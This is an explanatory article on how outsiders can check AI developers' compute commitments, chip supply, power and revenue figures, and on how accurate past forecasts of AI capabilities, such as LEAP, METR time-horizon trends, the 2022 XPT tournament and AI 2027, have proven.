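Anthropic's total computing commitments also seemed to jump within weeks. In late September Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals. Fortune counted $542–567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and Tom's Hardware counted $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO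 Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating such sums as fixed liabilities, because they mix firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

On 2 November Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports. About $70 billion is due within a year, and some payments run as late as 2045. The total excludes $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals have no fixed price. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. Purchase commitments alone, which exclude leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, so part of the increase since the start of the year is real.

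Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. Under its original deal with SpaceX, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The full term would have cost about $45 billion, but Anthropic could have left after paying less than $4 billion. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, and from early 2027 either can again leave on 90 days' notice. The SpaceX deal is therefore weak evidence of how much compute Anthropic expects to need in 2029, much weaker than the Amazon deal.

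### Converting one gigawatt

Checking these figures usually requires converting between units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) provides the main conversion factors used here, expressing different chips as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s. One example starts from a gigawatt of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling.

1. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much. With three H100s for every two GB200s, roughly OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025, one gigawatt runs about 585,000 chips, equivalent to 945,000 H100s.
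2. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The whole site could therefore do 5.9 × 10^28 operations in a year if it never paused.
3. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that and half the compute goes to training. The site then does about 1.2 × 10^28 training operations a year, or 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26.
4. At August 2025 contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for one H100 equivalent, a year's rent is $10.8–13.2 billion.

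The rent falls within Amodei's range of $10–15 billion, as does OpenAI's spending per gigawatt-year. OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025 while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, or about $14 billion per gigawatt-year if growth was steady.

The cost of building the site is less certain. Epoch AI (2025) put it at $29 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mentioned up to $50 billion. Part of the gap comes from how power is measured. Epoch AI uses facility power, which includes cooling and is 20–50% higher than IT power, so its estimate is equivalent to $35–44 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

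The table shows how much each assumption can change the number of training operations.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that goes to training | 10% | 66% | 6.6 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 |
| Chips | all H100 | all GB200 | 1.8 |
| Share of peak speed that chips achieve | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Meaning of "one gigawatt" | facility power, 50% above IT power | IT power | 1.5 |

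The training share matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to find out, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between training and other research. The high case counts all the compute that Anthropic didn't use to serve users as training. The low case assumes a developer that uses most of its research compute for experiments. The number of chips depends most on the chip generation. The dollar figure depends on whether it covers a year's rent or the cost of building the site, which is three or four times higher.

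### Chip supply

Outsiders can check a developer's compute plan against the total supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. OpenAI's plan for 2030 is therefore about as large as the whole world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI then used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The plan is possible, but only if supply keeps growing very fast or OpenAI takes a much larger share.

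Amodei's forecast for the industry can be checked more precisely. He told Patel that companies were building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If gigawatts grew at that rate, the midpoint of his 2026 range, 12.5, would become about 195 in 2029.

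Electrical power use should grow more slowly than computing power, however, because each generation of chips does more computing per watt. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This implies that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year at the largest sites. If efficiency improves at that rate across the industry, it would build about 67 gigawatts in 2029, less than a quarter of Amodei's figure.

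A confusion of units may explain most of the gap. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei said that compute was tripling each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. He told Patel he was doing the forecast's sums in his head, and he applied the tripling to gigawatts rather than to compute, so an outsider who reused his figure of 300 gigawatts would have repeated the mistake.

Supply doesn't follow a smooth trend either. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. When such a bottleneck eases, output can jump. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That was more computing power than Anthropic's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Supply checks are therefore most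 useful for judging several developers' plans together, since each plan may be feasible alone even when together they require more chips than the factories can make.

### Power and construction

Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the average load on the US grid but 90% of Britain's. A country as large as the United States can generate that much, so the harder problem is delivering it to particular sites in time. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

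Adding up requests for grid connections is a poor way to forecast demand. A developer that is still choosing between sites may apply to several utilities for one data centre, so the total counts it several times. The total can also miss some of the largest projects, because their owners plan to generate their own power off the grid, as Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) notes. Capacity also overstates consumption, because large AI data centres draw on average 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site with one gigawatt of IT power might have 1.2–1.5 gigawatts of facility capacity and therefore draw between 0.7 and 1.2 gigawatts on average.

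Tracking construction avoids the double counting. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate a site's power, and from that how much computing it can hold. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. It finds many of these sites through news reports, according to its *Methodology*, so unannounced sites are easier to miss. But its measurements don't depend on the announcements, so the images can show that a company has announced a gigawatt site and not started building it.

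This check works best one or two years ahead. Most of the large sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction, while much of what developers plan for 2030 doesn't exist yet. It should also catch delays, which seem to be common. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reporting that owners had delayed or cancelled about half of the US data centres that were due to open. The largest sites have still grown rapidly, which is consistent with widespread delays because the projects that went best set the records.

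Outsiders can also check the figures against suppliers' filings, because companies that sell shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced Anthropic's deals through its suppliers' documents. They found a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf that records a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. They also found a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Outsiders therefore know less about the terms of that deal, though its absence from the filings doesn't mean it is doubtful.

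### Spending and revenue

Growth in compute also has to be funded. Epoch AI calculated in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind one part of Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of TPU systems and lent $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Together these come to at most about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the other building costs above. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

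The loans are weaker evidence that Anthropic will need the compute. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, so those lenders could rely on Broadcom without believing Anthropic's forecast. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, so its lenders had to judge Anthropic themselves. They charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because they are last in line for repayment. The rate suggests they took the risk of default seriously but thought repayment likely.

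Outsiders can check revenue every quarter. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company forecasts $190–200 billion for 2028. Reaching that would require revenue to grow about 15% a quarter, compared with 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If growth falls below 15% and stays there, outsiders could see well before 2028 that the forecast is at risk.

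Even then, an outsider would need to find out why revenue was weak. Anthropic reports that it has more demand than compute, so the cause could be that customers have lost interest or that a data centre has opened late. Only a loss of interest would mean that Anthropic had ordered too much compute. Satellite images of the sites could help show which cause was responsible.

### When power and spending disagree

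Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 in two ways. It got the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips from the power figures OpenAI disclosed, and 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. The close agreement suggests that neither estimate is badly wrong, although both ultimately come from OpenAI's own records.

The two methods gave different results for Anthropic. OpenAI's April memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 75% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of what OpenAI spent.

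The 1.4 gigawatts is a rival's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, so it may be biased. OpenAI wrote the memo to show investors how far ahead it was, which gave it a reason to make Anthropic's capacity look small. Such a bias would have narrowed the gap between the two percentages.

Epoch AI suggests several other causes, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips, and differences in efficiency and accounting. Its estimates allow a rough test of the first two. A year's spending pays for the average fleet over the year, not the fleet in December, and Anthropic's fleet grew faster than OpenAI's during 2025. If both grew at steady rates, Anthropic's average fleet had about 63% as much computing power as OpenAI's. Anthropic spent only 42% as much, so it would have paid about a third less per unit of computing power. That is plausible because it relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's own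 chips, which cost less than Nvidia's.

The satellite evidence also favours the larger estimate of Anthropic's capacity. Two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s for Anthropic at the end of 2025, if Anthropic was the main user of both. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Google and Nvidia chips elsewhere. Together, these are consistent with Epoch AI's total of about 1.2 million. The estimates for the two sites don't rely on OpenAI's memo or Anthropic's bills.

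## How do outside forecasters predict AI capabilities, and how accurate have they been?

Outside forecasters predict AI capabilities by asking panels of people, extending trends in published test results, or building models of what drives those trends. Satellite images, which can show how much computing power a developer has, can't show what its next model will be able to do. Most of the forecasts that have come due looked only one to three years ahead.

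### Panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. LEAP isn't purely an outside panel, because 20 of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

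The panel gets five or six questions about once a month. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score in 2030, members usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. For an event, they give a probability. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The institute also rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people the best expected score when they report what they really believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

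To combine the answers, the institute usually takes the median of the members' medians. It first weights the experts so that they resemble the group it set out to invite. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of that group but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI developers were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of the target group. Correcting for these differences barely changed the results. The weights can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, which may include a willingness to spend 44 minutes a month on forecasts.

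The experts disagreed a lot, which the combined figure doesn't show. Across the first three surveys, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On one question, the top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

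### Trend lines

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, exponential growth fitted models' horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Anyone can therefore forecast with

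H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the number of days ahead and D is the doubling time.

Choosing the doubling time, D, is difficult because it depends on the period used to estimate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 on METR's updated tasks. Extending that by about 400 days, to the end of 2026, gives horizons of 22, 44 and 120 hours for the three doubling times. Even a simple extension of the trend therefore involves a judgement that can change the forecast more than fivefold.

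Which period's trend to extend depends on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, but that once this takes up a large share of their compute, it can't keep growing faster than their total compute. The argument is sensible, but the slowdown was not visible by October 2026, when METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate. Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the older trend may also be a poor baseline.

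Some of the faster doubling came from a change in the tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Time horizon estimates dropped by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At 131 days per doubling, a 20% reduction is about six weeks of progress.

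The bigger problem is that models are becoming too capable for the test to measure. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five and estimated the rest. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. All three forecasts above exceed 16 hours, so METR's current tasks couldn't show which was right.

### Explicit models

A trend line can't show what happens if the causes of the trend change, so the AI Futures Project tries to represent those causes in its AI Futures Model. The model's inputs are growth rates for compute and research labour, and estimates of AI's current coding ability based on evidence such as time horizons, uplift and revenue. It simulates many futures with different values for these inputs to estimate how likely milestones such as the Automated Coder are to arrive by different dates, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

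The group also uses a much simpler version, in which uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a constant rate. Then

months until Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)]

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, chose 2 for today's uplift, 20 for an Automated Coder's and 5 months for the doubling time. The formula gives 21 months. With an uplift of 1.2 today, which was the top of METR's measured range, it gives 33 months.

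Writing the forecast down like this lets a critic object to one number and see how much it matters. The published forecast is still a judgement informed by the model, because people choose the numbers and adjust the results afterwards. One member of the group cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for what the model leaves out.

### The 2022 tournament

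In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

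| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives 2.3% to an event that then happens may just be unlucky, but bad luck is a less likely explanation for four such misses. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. One misjudgement about that could have caused every miss in the table.

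The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Superforecasters also expected less progress than experts in green technology, and there they were more accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. A general scepticism about new technology would explain why superforecasters did worse than experts on AI and better on green technology.

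The institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. This reflects poorly on panels, but the comparison pooled all 38 questions, and many of them concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits mechanical rules. The result doesn't show that extrapolating trends in 2022 would have predicted an olympiad gold.

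### The 2025 survey

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes them as fairly junior. Half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The respondents were therefore very different from the XPT's, and they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three.

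The last column of the table compares the rise the median respondent expected with the actual rise. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no change scores 0.

| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
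| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

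On the five benchmarks, the median respondent predicted an average of 90% of the actual rise. Some of that accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly exact because it pooled forecasts made before the announcement, whose median was about 30% too low, with forecasts made after it, whose median was about 10% too high.

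The respondents' uncertainty was also about right on the benchmarks. Many gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Each question had more than a hundred ranges but only one outcome, so slightly different outcomes could have changed these percentages a lot.

The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench, which tests hacking ability. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because they would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were as much about what developers would disclose as about what models could do.

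The same problem affected the questions on risk levels. OpenAI rated its models' dangers in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise by one level. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. On the other three, the median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much from that score. On weapons, forecasters rightly doubted that models would invent novel threats, but failed to anticipate how much models could help people with only basic training.

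Revenue was the largest underestimate. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which gives about $22 billion when applied to the correct starting figure. In proportional terms, the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error, and faster growth than forecast accounts for the rest.

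A good score on questions like these is weak evidence of who is right on bigger ones. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Some of the best-known believers in rapid progress did well individually. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In the XPT, there was also no consistent link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

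### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made dated predictions about benchmarks, compute, revenue and uplift. In mid-2026 the group compared these predictions with real events and estimated that progress had run at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, a development predicted for 12 months after publication would arrive after 16 months. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

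The forecasters deserve credit for checking their predictions, but they graded themselves. They chose which predictions to count and how to average them, and they say the result depends on both choices. This time they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and left out a prediction about Chinese compute because they had too little data. They also lowered their estimate of what uplift had been when the scenario began, which partly explains why uplift now appears furthest behind schedule.

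A single pace also can't measure the accuracy of predictions about what people will do. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors concede that this doesn't seem to have happened.

Outside graders may disagree about whether a forecast was too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz read METR's November report on Anthropic as putting the acceleration of research several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s forecast. He and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, could both be right, because the project had graded many quantities in the summer and he was looking at one in the autumn. The project's later forecasts were also too cautious. In early 2026 it reported that AI's progress in coding over the previous three to five months had been faster than it expected.

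### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

Many of LEAP's questions are about 2030 or 2040, but some forecasts are already known to be too low, because a record score can't fall. In mid-2025 the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. Todd's figure for the best score as of September 2026 is 94%.

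A crude rule would have done better. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right, within two years of release. FrontierMath came out in late 2024, so applying the rule regardless of how hard the problems looked would have predicted saturation by about the end of 2026.

LEAP's forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that models would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the panel's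 forecasts for the end of the year.

The experts' longer forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect 8-hour tasks until 2030, and going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter doublings. Together, the two medians imply that the doubling time would suddenly lengthen from seven months to about three years. METR's data showed no sign of such a severe slowdown. The two medians may have come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert expected one. Superforecasters predicted 2028, so unlike in 2022, they expected faster progress than the experts did on this question.

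Biologists made a similar mistake about existing AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported a study in which most experts did not expect AI to reach a critical threshold, matching a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, until 2030. Models crossed it in early 2025, before the institute released the forecasts. The experts may have answered before anyone had published that result, so they weren't necessarily ignoring known evidence.

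Skilled forecasters who followed AI closely also underestimated its progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence on its own, since its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Stronger evidence came from the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours, 14 of which the model could complete at least sometimes.

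Trend extrapolation also underestimated progress on a less familiar measure, the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The study *Think Fast* fitted data from 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and estimated that it could probably handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks were nearly too easy for the model, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

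AI Digest's survey for 2026 has no final results yet because it uses data up to 31 December. One of its questions asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizons. Traders on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 70% chance that it would be under four and a half months. They seem to have accepted the faster trend, though they were still very unsure how fast it was.

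### Which way the errors lean

Outside forecasters have predicted benchmark scores well when the deadline was a year away, the starting score was public and the trend continued. They have done much worse on revenue, dangerous capabilities and scores several years ahead. Their large errors about capabilities have mostly been underestimates, and broad panels have made bigger errors than people who follow AI closely. It isn't clear how much of that difference comes from expertise, because the panels were usually also forecasting further ahead.

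The lean toward caution isn't universal. The 2025 respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, by its authors' own assessment. Forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence haven't moved steadily in one direction either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of named forecasters. In 2025 only Todd moved to an earlier date, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If they had simply been too cautious all along, they should have moved earlier in both years. Instead, they seem to have reacted together to how disappointing or impressive the latest models were.

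Several of the underestimates started from out-of-date data. The revenue forecasts started from an August figure, and LEAP's horizon forecasts started from a record that a newer model had already doubled. This part of the error is the easiest to fix, because fixing it doesn't require predicting the future. Developers' access to unreleased models also helps them most with this part.

Even accurate forecasts of benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how well AI handles real work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long,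 respectively.

METR times people who are new to the code, which would explain a gap of up to ten times but still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The benchmark-based horizons are also extrapolations beyond what METR can measure reliably. Naam's evidence on growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant difference between the two ways of timing tasks would affect the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Employees may have been handing over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. If they weren't, outsiders who have been underestimating test scores could also be overestimating how much research AI can do unaided.

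## How can two forecasts be compared fairly?

A fair comparison starts by getting both forecasters to answer the same question. A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating its usefulness, so who looks more accurate depends on what is asked.

### Matching the question

1. Match the event. List what an AI system must do to count, because "AGI" means different things to different people.
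2. Match the date, including what has to happen by then. A developer may count a model when it finishes training, while an outsider has to wait until the public hears of it.
3. Match the conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% if no government intervenes and 20% if one does, and thinks intervention 25% likely. The forecast to set beside an unconditional one is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.
4. Match the information date, the last date on which each forecaster could have used new evidence.
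5. Match the form of the answer. Compare a median with a median, or two probabilities for the same deadline.

For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, had a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), on the day the tournament closed, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weak AGI" in 2028, an apparent gap of 32 years.

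But the two forecasts concern different events. To count in the XPT, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. These criteria are stricter than Metaculus's for weak AGI but looser than its criteria for strong AGI, which its users expected in 2040. Under the XPT's definition, Metaculus users would presumably have chosen a date between their dates for weak and strong AGI, so the real gap is between 20 and 32 years.

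Comparing forecasts at the same probability can eliminate an apparent gap between them. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, which means they gave it about a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. Suppose a developer had said in 2022 that such a system "could" exist by 2035. That date is 25 years earlier than the superforecasters' forecast of 2060, but if "could" meant a 5% chance, both forecasts gave about the same probability for 2035.

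The Metaculus and XPT forecasts at least used information up to the same date. Hadshar also lists two other forecasts side by side. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, and the XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Samotsvety made its forecast in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and the superforecasters made theirs before. The two forecasts are also about different events, so it's hard to say how much the forecasters disagreed.

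Some of the gap may remain because people answer inconsistently. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would, in some year before 2070, grow to more than 15% above its previous peak. They gave only 3% for the same event by 2100, although a later deadline can't make it less likely. The experts gave 16% and 10% for the same two dates. A difference of only a few points between an insider and an outsider may therefore be no larger than the inconsistency within each panel's own answers.

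### Comparing inputs before the outcome is known

Once the questions match, the next step is to find out why the answers differ. This is easiest when one forecast comes from an explicit model, because the model can be run with the other forecaster's numbers.

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model of when transformative AI will arrive. It uses scaling laws to estimate how much computing such an AI would take, and projects when a developer could afford that much. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) replaced Epoch AI's inputs with the XPT panels' answers wherever the tournament had asked a similar question.

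| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run (Epoch AI: 2023; panels: 2024) | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly efficiency gain from better algorithms | 1.6–4.5× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
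| Model's probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Epoch AI's median and the superforecasters' are 29 years apart, but their probabilities differ by 32 percentage points for 2050 and only 14 for 2100. The size of the disagreement depends on the deadline, and neither figure is more correct than the other, so it helps to report more than one deadline.

Changing one input at a time showed that growth in spending mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered. Growth compounds, so over ten years spending rises at least 19-fold at Epoch AI's rates and at most 2.8-fold at the superforecasters'. The gap between starting costs of $35 million and $60 million equals less than two years of growth, even at Epoch AI's slowest rate.

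The inputs also need to match, and these didn't match perfectly. Epoch AI's growth rate extrapolates a recent trend, while the panels' rates are averages from 2024 to 2050. Growth at the top of Epoch AI's range couldn't last until 2050, because a single training run that year would cost more than ten times the world's annual output. Epoch AI also had later information, since it drew on studies from December 2022 and from 2023, while the XPT closed in October 2022.

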